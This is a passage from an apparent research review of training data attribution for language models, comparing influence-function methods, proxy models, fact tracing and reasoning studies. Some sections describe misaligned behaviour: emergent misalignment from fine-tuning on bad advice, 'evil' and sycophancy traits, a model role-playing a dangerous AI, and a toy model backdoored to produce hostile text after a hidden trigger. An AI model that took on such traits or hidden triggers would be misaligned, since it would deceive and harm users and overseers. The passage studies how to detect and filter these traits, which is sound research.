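| A binary search program with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search program in another language |
| A plan for making paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | An article on machines that resist human control |

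The small model's highest-scoring training sequences share words with the query, while the large model's share its subject or the kind of reasoning it requires. For the Bieber query, all of the small model's top 50 sequences contained keywords from the answer. The large model's top 50 contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

The trend did not appear for every kind of query. For simple facts, such as which index measures inflation, the top 100 sequences often contained the necessary information at every model size. For famous quotations, all of the top 100 contained nearly the same passage at every size.

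Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence crosses languages. They took the ten highest-scoring English sequences for each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences again. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew steadily with model size. This is a good test because the translated queries share few words with the sequences. However, it covers only two queries, and a small model may show little influence across languages because it knows little Korean.

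The examples in the table are illustrations, not a random selection. Some came second, third or fourth in their rankings, and Grosse and colleagues skipped several repetitive texts in the small model's results. They also left out sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, using this ratio:

√(sum of squared token scores) / (sum of absolute token scores) > 2/3

The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do, so the filter mostly removes sequences where one or two tokens have most of the influence. The filter applied to all model sizes, so it is unlikely to have created the trend, but the filtered lists contain fewer single-word matches than the raw rankings.

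The choice of queries could explain part of the trend. The assistant that wrote many of the answers used a larger model than any of the four in the study. The smallest model would have assigned low probability to many words in these answers, and low-probability words contribute most to a query's gradient. Its top sequences would be texts that make those words, such as "Nickelback", more likely. The comparison would be fairer if it used answers that each model is likely to generate itself.

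### Other findings from the 2023 study

Word order had a surprisingly large effect on the scores. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top-scoring sequences mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. To test this, Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored sentences they had written themselves. Rewording a sentence made little difference if the name still came last, but putting the name first lowered the score considerably. Deleting the words about the presidency from the name-first sentence did not change the score further, so the remaining influence came only from the name.

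The same thing happened with English-to-Mandarin translation. The researchers report that putting the Mandarin text first reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, but in the example they print, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. A sequence with only the Mandarin text scored 0.020. The pattern was consistent across model sizes.

Their explanation is that a model uses its lower layers to process the words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next one. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first president" would then change how the model reads the name but not how it predicts it. This is plausible, but a full training run could still teach the model to connect the two directions in a way that influence functions miss.

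When the researchers averaged over 25,000 high-scoring sequences for the largest model, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers, but it was less even for individual queries. Simple facts and memorised quotations had more influence in the upper layers, while mathematics, programming and translation had more in the middle. The top sequences were usually related to the query by theme when the researchers used only the middle third of the layers, but shared words with the query when they used only the lower or upper third. A score from the last layer alone could therefore make a large model appear to rely on word matches much more than it does.

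In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the largest model, no sequence scored above 1 for any of eight queries. Producing a long answer requires a much larger rise in log-probability, so Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many sequences together.

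This conclusion may be right, but it relies on the absolute size of the scores, which can also be low when a model has memorised a text. For the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top-scoring sequence contained the exact sentence but scored only 0.009. The model probably predicts the line with great confidence, and the training data probably repeats it many times, so one more copy would add almost nothing.

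The texts themselves are better evidence against copying. In six tests with famous passages, the top sequences always contained the passage, so the method can find obvious copies. The researchers found no copied sentences or paragraphs in the assistant's ordinary answers. When the assistant played a dangerous AI, the largest model's top sequences were mostly science fiction or articles about AI risk. Grosse and colleagues take this as evidence of imitation but only weak evidence against planning, because a huge number of texts could each contribute a little to an ability to plan.

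Later work partly supports this. The TrackStar fact-tracing study reports that influential texts also become more likely to state the relevant fact as models grow. *Under the Influence* found that high-scoring sentences for small GPT-2-style models mostly repeated the query's words, which fits the results for the 810-million-parameter model. But it also criticises studies of pretraining data for not checking whether the top texts have the property that matters for the prediction. In the 2023 study, crowdworkers judged most of the top sequences relevant, but nobody retrained the models without them. The evidence for a shift from words to themes is therefore stronger for the scores than for what the models learn from.

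### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Even if two models have different top sequences, they could still respond similarly to large changes in the training data. *Small-to-Large Generalization* tested this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific papers. Algorithms selected the other four, including one designed to be as unhelpful as possible. The researchers measured each model's loss on six sets of test text and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model lower loss also did so for a large one.

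The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million. The small models used 175 times less computation, because the large ones had about 13 times as many parameters and trained on about 13 times as much text. Models with about 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less computation than the large ones, still agreed well with them on four of the test sets, but agreed less on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of questions.

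A proxy model can be useful even if it is bad at the task. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses tracked those of the large model. Loss can improve before accuracy does. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 after training on one dataset and 0.20 after training on another, while a wrong answer has 0.30 in both cases. The model is wrong both times, but its loss on the right answer is 0.69 lower with the second dataset.

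Agreement was less reliable for individual test questions. The small and large models' losses correlated strongly on most questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but less strongly on those in SQuAD. The experiment also varied whole datasets rather than single articles. Replacing Wikipedia with computer documentation has a large effect on any language model, but the effect of removing one article is tiny and could easily differ between sizes.

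The paper did test scores for individual training examples, but with image classifiers. It computed TRAK scores with classifiers of different widths and measured each set's LDS for the widest one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS was 0.21 with the widest classifier's own scores and only slightly lower, 0.19, with the smallest proxy's. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest classifier.

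An LDS of 0.21 is low, though, even if some of the shortfall comes from the randomness of training. The small models matched scores that were not very accurate. The researchers acknowledge that better attribution methods could depend more on model size. The result is encouraging for image classifiers, but it is not evidence that scores for single texts carry over between language models.

The strong correlations this work reports for language models were between losses after training on different datasets, and the comparison did not involve influence scores. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, therefore overstates the result when it cites this work as showing that influence estimates from small models correlate highly with those from larger ones.

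The closest test with text used TRAK scores to choose training data. The researchers scored 80 million pieces of text with each of three proxies, which had 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on each proxy's highest-scoring texts. All three selections led to better results than random text on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The benefit began to shrink when the computation used to train the proxy fell to about a quarter of the large model's. This supports using a somewhat smaller proxy to choose data, a task that only requires the selected texts to be useful on average.

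The paper estimates that training a proxy with 125 million parameters and scoring all the text takes 4.3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, 82 times fewer than the 3.5 × 10²² needed with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training accounts for less than 1 percent of the small proxy's total, because nearly all the operations go into computing and compressing the gradients.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, studied proxies for models whose parameters are secret. They assumed that an outsider has the training data and can train a proxy. Proxies from the same broad family as the target, such as transformers, gave good approximations even when they differed from it in size. Proxies from other families failed, even when the researchers also trained them to imitate the target's outputs.

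They also found that untrained models gave informative scores. Scoring with an untrained model saves computation, but the finding makes agreement between models harder to interpret. An untrained model has learned nothing, so its scores can reflect only the data and the design of the network. For instance, two texts that share many next tokens have similar gradients in the output weights even before training. If two trained models agree no more than such overlaps would produce, their agreement is not evidence of what they learned. Including an untrained model in every comparison would help separate this kind of agreement from agreement due to training.

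### Filtering data that causes emergent misalignment

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) tested transfer between language models by removing examples and retraining. It studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Its three datasets, on cars, careers and education, each contained 5,900 questions with wrong or unsafe answers.

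Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, it answered each of 44 test questions ten times. The questions covered subjects such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 percent of the answers were aligned.

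To score the training data, the researchers compared each example's gradient with a combined gradient for the model's own test answers. In the combined gradient, answers that were worse than average for their question had the opposite sign from better ones, which cancels out features that all the answers share, such as being in English. The researchers calculated the scores with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity of compressed gradients, then removed examples and retrained the model 12 times, with different starting parameters and data orders. The table gives the results for career advice with EK-FAC. It also includes WildGuard, the safety classifier from the DATE-LM tests, which ranked the same examples by how harmful they looked.

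| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Without the 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Without the 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| Without the 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

Every example was bad advice, yet removing the lowest-scoring fifth made the model worse. Those examples were milder and may have diluted the effect of the absurd ones. One high-scoring answer told a paralegal who wanted to work in software to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. A low-scoring one recommended a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but could pass for an honest mistake.

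The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. The researchers divided the data by score into ten equal groups and trained a model on each one. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the highest-scoring group raised the misalignment rate by 20 percentage points, and training on the lowest-scoring group lowered it by the same amount. The rates for the groups in between generally followed the scores. Even the low-scoring examples still produced misaligned models.

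Some of the difference reflects how well the model learned the original task. Training on only the lowest-scoring fifth of examples reduced bad answers within the training data's subject from about 95 percent to just under 80 percent. So these examples were less effective at teaching the model to give bad advice both in that subject and in others.

In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, while EK-FAC made more mistakes. But removing EK-FAC's top-ranked examples reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's. The same pattern appeared in the FTRACE-TREX removal test, where the method that was worse at finding the expected examples was better at identifying those that influenced the model.

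Paulo and colleagues could not explain why particular examples mattered. High-scoring answers tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these qualities had less effect than selecting it by influence. An example's length and training loss were poor predictors of its score. The weak result for loss is a further reason not to treat a large error coefficient as a sign that an example matters for a particular behaviour.

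Deletion worked better for Paulo and colleagues than in the abstention experiments by Luo and colleagues. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5 percent of their data, whereas Paulo and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20 percent, used a dataset in which every example taught the behaviour, and averaged over more runs. Even so, most of the misalignment remained.

### Using one model's scores on another

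The researchers repeated the filtering with gradient cosines on ten more Qwen and Llama models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned after fine-tuning. When the scores came from a model's own gradients, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the training examples always led to less misalignment in that model than removing the lowest-scoring fifth.

The models did not agree closely on which examples those were. For advice about cars, most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. For example, if repeated runs correlate at 0.8, a correlation of 0.45 between two models would rise to only about 0.56 without the noise.

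The high agreement between seeds also contrasts sharply with the near-zero correlations that Lee and colleagues found between training runs on arithmetic. Lee and colleagues followed long stretches of training from random starting parameters, whereas Paulo and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the same pretrained model and compared gradients at the end. Models fine-tuned this way remain similar, so their gradients should be similar too. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that the scores are repeatable, but the evidence that they are useful comes from the retraining results.

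Scores from one model still had some effect when used on another. For OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured the gap in misalignment between removing the lowest-scoring fifth of examples and removing the highest-scoring fifth. The gap was generally largest with a model's own scores. Another model's scores tended to agree with them on the broad direction, but not on which examples were most and least influential.

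The size of the model that supplied the scores poorly predicted how well they transferred. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, scores from the smallest model worked best on the 3-billion-parameter model, and scores from the 14-billion-parameter model worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model. But those 14-billion-parameter scores produced only half the gap that the 7-billion-parameter model's own scores did. Transfer between two models could work much better in one direction than in the other, and the pattern varied between the three subjects.

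Using scores from a model in the same family did not reliably help either. Some of the best borrowed scores for Qwen and Llama models came from a model of a different family and size. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' study, where Qwen, Llama and OLMo would count as one family because they are all transformers. A shared broad design may be necessary for scores to transfer, but these results show that it is not enough to predict how well they transfer.

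Luo and colleagues report a similarly uneven pattern for rewritten examples. They ranked training data with a 1-billion-parameter model and rewrote the responses of the selected examples for three other models, including larger models and models from other families. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with the target model's own ranking. If the scores measured something specific to each model, another model's scores should rarely produce a stronger effect. The result therefore fits the simpler explanation that the scores pick out questions on the right subject.

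A proxy model's ranking can be good enough for choosing training data, and a quick filtering test on the target model would show whether it works. Explaining why a particular model made a particular prediction is more demanding, because the exact examples at the top matter, and these differed between the models in the misalignment study. It is safer to shortlist many examples with a small model and then score them with the model whose prediction needs explaining.

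## What high-scoring examples say about facts, reasoning and traits

A ranking of training examples is only useful if someone can interpret the examples at the top. Researchers have tried to interpret them for factual answers, simple mathematics and unwanted traits such as malice. The top examples were often not the ones a person would have picked, and it can be hard to tell whether this is due to how the model learned or how the score works.

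### Stating a fact and moving an answer

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which introduced TrackStar, searched for the sources of 5,415 facts. Each query was a sentence to complete, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", with "USA" as the answer. The searches covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then all 365 million web passages used to pretrain the paper's 8-billion-parameter model.

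They judged the results by mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the first text that states the fact appears, and by the retrieved texts' effect on the model. To measure this effect, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average change over the top ten texts, in percentage points.

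| Search method | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | Pretraining data: reciprocal rank | Pretraining data: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 | 0.687 | +0.83 |
| Text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31 | 0.636 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90 | 0.338 | +2.11 |

BM25 is much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but TrackStar's texts raise the answer's probability more than twice as much. Wikipedia sentences annotated as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points. TrackStar's top ten sentences had a larger average effect, although most of them can't be annotated sentences, since there are only 2.5 of those per fact on average.

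TrackStar's advantage over BM25 comes partly from the design of the test. A gradient score estimates how a small training step on a text would change the model's prediction on the query, and the test measures the effect of such a step. BM25 isn't designed to estimate this effect.

The test also starts from the finished model, so it shows which texts would change the model's predictions now, and these may not be the texts it learned a fact from. Suppose the model learned early in training that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, from a passage that states it. The model now predicts "Warsaw" in that passage almost perfectly, so another training step on it changes little. A passage about other people from Warsaw, which the model still predicts badly, could raise the probability of the correct answer more, even if it contributed less to learning the fact originally.

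The gap between examples that state a fact and examples that influence a model's answer is not unique to pretraining. The TrackStar paper notes that Park and colleagues had found a similar gap in models fine-tuned on facts.

Many of TrackStar's top passages seem to affect the model's general expectations about an answer. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. A model that knows nothing about Shumye could still use the name to guess an Ethiopian city, and the correct answer is Addis Ababa. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage mentioned his birth in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast announcement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

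The mix of passages in the top ten depended on how often the pretraining data mentioned a fact's two entities together. For facts with 100 to 1,000 joint mentions, almost 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one entity's name. Rarer facts had more partial matches. The share of passages stating the fact also fell for facts with more than 10,000 joint mentions. Some of those queries were badly formed, such as one that asked for the country of a place called "City". The model may have learned the other facts so early that their gradients were small by the end of training.

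TrackStar's top results stated the queried fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. The researchers suggest that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. A simpler explanation is that better models know more of the facts. The queries came from a larger set of facts, of which the smallest model answered 16.3 percent correctly and the largest 32.4 percent. If a model has never learned a fact, it may hold no trace of the fact's source, and the gradient for the right answer will mostly reflect names and common answers. Comparing the models only on facts they all answer correctly would help separate these explanations.

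### Procedures in mathematical reasoning

If a model works out an answer instead of recalling it, the most influential documents might explain the method without containing the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tests for this pattern in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It uses EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each.

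Each model had 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries. The reasoning queries covered two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. Both models also had queries about finding the slope of a line through two points. Each query included the model's full answer with its intermediate steps.

The researchers then searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answers. The table gives the share of queries for which they found one.

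| Queries | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The gap is large, but the search for reasoning answers is stricter. A fact counts as found if one document contains it, whereas a reasoning answer counts only if the documents together cover every step. If the top 500 documents contained the answer to each step 27 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, they would contain both answers for a two-step arithmetic problem only about 7 percent of the time.

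Counting individual documents gives a smaller gap between facts and reasoning. For the smaller model, a wider search found 43 documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and 9 of them ranked in the top 0.02 percent. It also found 73 documents with the answer to a factual question, and 35 of those ranked in the top 0.02 percent. Answers therefore ranked higher for facts, but documents with the answer to a single reasoning step were sometimes important too.

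Comparing queries with each other gives stronger evidence. If a document teaches a general method, it should have a similar influence on every problem that uses the method. Ruis and colleagues therefore correlated the 5 million document scores for one query with those for another. The average correlation between two factual queries was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one, while the average between two slope problems was 0.32 in the smaller model.

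For each group of queries, they also counted how many pairs within the group had a higher correlation than any pair with one query in the group and one outside it.

| Queries | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 |
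| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

The evidence for shared procedures is good for slopes but weak for linear equations, where Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to superficial features. The documents also fit this pattern. For every slope problem given to the larger model, and for 16 of the 20 given to the smaller one, the top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating a slope.

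Formatting accounts for some of the correlation. Two slope solutions that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair had the same method and answer, −22, but one solution had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. To test for such effects, the researchers wrote control queries that only looked like reasoning problems, such as "The slope of the line is −22. What is the slope of the line?" The document scores for this query had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the smaller model's slope problems, and the other control queries mostly showed no correlation either.

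These controls rule out the question's wording as the main explanation, but not the solution's layout. A written solution is mostly phrases such as "change in y" and "substituting the values", and only a few tokens are calculated numbers. Documents that help the model write those phrases will score high for every slope problem, however the model calculates the numbers. Scoring only the numbers, or using control queries with the same layout but a different procedure, would test arithmetic better.

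The prominence of code is also hard to interpret. Text from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange was 50 to 62 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning as in the pretraining data. But code was also over-represented among the documents with the most negative scores and in the rankings for the control queries. So code has a large effect on this kind of text in both directions, and the effect isn't specific to reasoning.

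Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing fine-tuning data and retraining. They started with 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction, and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. Accuracy after retraining was 38 percent, compared with 57 percent when they removed random examples and 43 percent when they removed examples chosen by gradient products. This supports the claim that the scores can find useful data. Testing the claim about pretraining would still require pretraining a model without the documents on slopes.

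### Concept directions for traits

Traits are harder to trace because no single response defines them. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives violent advice about revenge that also mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. An ordinary influence score uses the gradient of the loss over every token in the response, so a training example can score high by making the legal vocabulary more likely, even if it contains no malice.

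In a simplified example, parameter space has two directions, one that affects malice and one that affects legal language. If the response's gradient is (1, 3), an article on tax law with gradient (0, 1) scores 3, while a malicious text on another subject, with gradient (1, 0), scores 1. The scores correctly measure how much each text would make this response more likely, but the person asking wanted to know about malice.

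Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response's loss with a measure of the trait itself. They start with a vector v that represents the trait in the hidden states of one layer. The inner product of v with the hidden state a measures how strongly the trait is present. The score for a training example z is then

score = −∇(v · a) · H⁻¹g_z

where the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters, H is the Hessian and g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. The minus sign is there because training on z moves the parameters against g_z, so a positive score means that the example strengthens the trait. In the simplified example, the query's direction becomes (1, 0), and the tax article scores zero. Real concept gradients are less clean because they still depend on the text of the response.

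The researchers grouped training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features that people can often label. For the revenge response, the top groups under ordinary influence had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Under Concept Influence, the top groups' labels included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of these groups' influence came from the malicious training examples. The paper reports that the top group's score under Concept Influence was nearly 2,000 times the highest ordinary score, but the ratio means little because Concept Influence measures a change in a hidden state and ordinary influence measures a change in loss.

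In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half was biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to mathematics problems, depending on the dataset. They removed examples by score, retrained the models, and had another language model grade them for "evil" and for sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement. Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. With insecure code, training on all the data gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a small group of high-scoring examples gave one about ten times as high.

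Two simpler methods need no gradients. The vector filter scores an example by v · a, where a is the hidden state for that example. Projection difference starts from the same score and subtracts the score of the model's own answer to the prompt, because training on a response the model would already give changes little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence.

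The simple methods did well when the training data resembled the behavior being tested. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on two of the datasets. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the incorrect math solutions, where nothing in the text looks evil. An estimate of the effect of training is most useful for data like this.

The vector filter, the simplest method, worked best on ordinary post-training data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a public collection of assistant conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of conversations that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, but the difference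 was within the error bars.

These results are good evidence for describing the trait directly. They are weaker evidence that curvature and parameter gradients are worth the extra computation when the bad examples are easy to recognise. The scores also depend on what the vector v represents, so if it represents violent language rather than malice, examples with violent language will score highest.

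### Questions that the scores can help answer

Scores are good at finding candidate causes, because they can narrow hundreds of millions of texts to a few that a person can read. For 51.5 percent of factual queries, TrackStar's top ten passages included at least one that stated the fact. For 28.5 percent of 1,592 model answers marked wrong, the top ten included a passage supporting the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

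The search can work even when nobody knows exactly what to look for. Kowal and colleagues trained a toy model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text after a hidden trigger. They then looked for internal features that had appeared only because of this training, without using the trigger or the hostile text to choose them. When they scored the training data against those features, the planted examples ranked near the top, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946. Because the model was so small, this test was much easier than finding a hidden behavior in a large model.

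Comparing classes of data is often safer than interpreting one document, because random errors partly cancel in an average over thousands of documents. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, patterns across types of text were stable even though the rankings of individual blocks were not. Such comparisons still need control queries, as the results for code show.

Scores can also narrow down which removals to test, and retraining without a few high-scoring groups is often feasible for fine-tuning. The DROP and trait experiments both found groups whose removal had a larger effect than a simple baseline. Choosing new training data is a different task. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train on next.

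### Which mechanism computes the answer

An influence score can't identify the mechanism that produces an answer, because it combines the effects of many parameters into one number. A model might have memorized that 3 × 7 is 21 or might calculate it, and a page of multiplication exercises could score high in either case. The scores in the study by Ruis and colleagues also excluded the attention layers, where some of the reasoning may take place.

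The best reply is to score examples by their effect on a mechanism that researchers have already found. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this with induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. Chen and colleagues replaced the query's loss with a measure of this copying behavior, and used only the gradients of the head's own parameters.

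One study tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the stretch of training in which induction heads form. Removing at most 10 percent of the training examples, chosen for their high scores, delayed the formation of the heads, and duplicating such examples made them form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. Many of the top examples were repetitive code, markup or meaningless strings, which makes sense because induction heads copy repeated patterns.

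The researchers also had a language model write programs that generate new text with the structure of the top examples but not their content. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 percent, which is strong evidence that repetition itself helps the heads form.

This approach depends on other interpretability methods to find the head and work out what it does. It also leaves out the indirect effects of training on earlier parts of the network that feed into the head. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the idea to refusals. It fits a simple linear model of how internal features relate to refusing a request, then estimates how individual fine-tuning examples would change it. The explanation can only be as accurate as the linear model.

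### Dividing credit among redundant documents

When Ruis and colleagues asked a model to name the tallest mountain in the world, four of the ten highest-scoring documents contained the answer, at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7. The scores don't justify giving the first document the most credit because, as with the two Warsaw documents, each score estimates the effect of changing one document while the others stay in the training data.

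Greater accuracy wouldn't solve this, because a group's effect doesn't determine how to split it among the members. Data Shapley values and shares of the existing weights are both reasonable rules for splitting it, and they can give different results.

Defenders of the scores can reply that many uses don't require dividing credit among documents. Someone who wants to remove a fact needs to find all the documents the model learned it from, which can be possible even when many documents contain the same fact. Yu and colleagues found nearly all the documents about each invented function, even with 50 per function, using their modified loss and token scores. Paying authors does require dividing credit, though, and the researchers warn against relying on current document scores for copyright and credit.

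### Whether an example was necessary

A high score can't establish that a model needed an example to make a prediction, because the model might have learned the same thing from other data. In *Under the Influence*, for example, models trained without the sentences that supported known facts still got most of those facts right.

Chen and colleagues describe their high-scoring examples as necessary for induction heads to develop, but models trained without those examples eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the training examples during the critical period. So the high-scoring examples affected when the heads formed, but no small group of them was necessary for the heads to form.

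The best reply is to retrain the model without the examples, as *Under the Influence* did, and make a claim only about the removed group, because any one example in it may have been unnecessary. This supports statements such as "without these sentences, this training run would not have learned the fact". A difference between the two models could still come from randomness in training, so the claim needs several runs.

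### Data that was never scored

A ranking covers only the scored data. Ruis and colleagues scored 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. Suppose 20 documents in the full data demonstrate a rare trick, and a random subset contains one document in a thousand. The subset then has a 98 percent chance of including none of the 20, and its highest-ranked document could be much less important than any of them.

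The researchers acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the subset missed, which could reverse their conclusion. They reply that the documents they found are clearly relevant, that the scores for similar problems correlate, and that the control queries mostly don't show the same pattern. They also think it unlikely that a model would learn basic subtraction and multiplication from a few rare texts. This argument is convincing for such simple tasks, but would be less convincing for an advanced proof technique that appears in only a handful of papers.

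A random subset is much better for comparing common types of data, because it contains many examples of each. For rare sources, the best approach is to score every example, as TrackStar's developers did for their pretraining data. They stored 87 terabytes of gradients for a model with 8 billion parameters, and limited the size of each gradient to save memory.

The scores can also omit later stages of training. Ruis and colleagues studied answers from instruction-tuned models but scored only pretraining documents, citing earlier research that suggests such tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. That may be true of the arithmetic, but the models could have learned to write out numbered steps largely from the tuning data. This step-by-step format accounts for part of the correlations between their queries.
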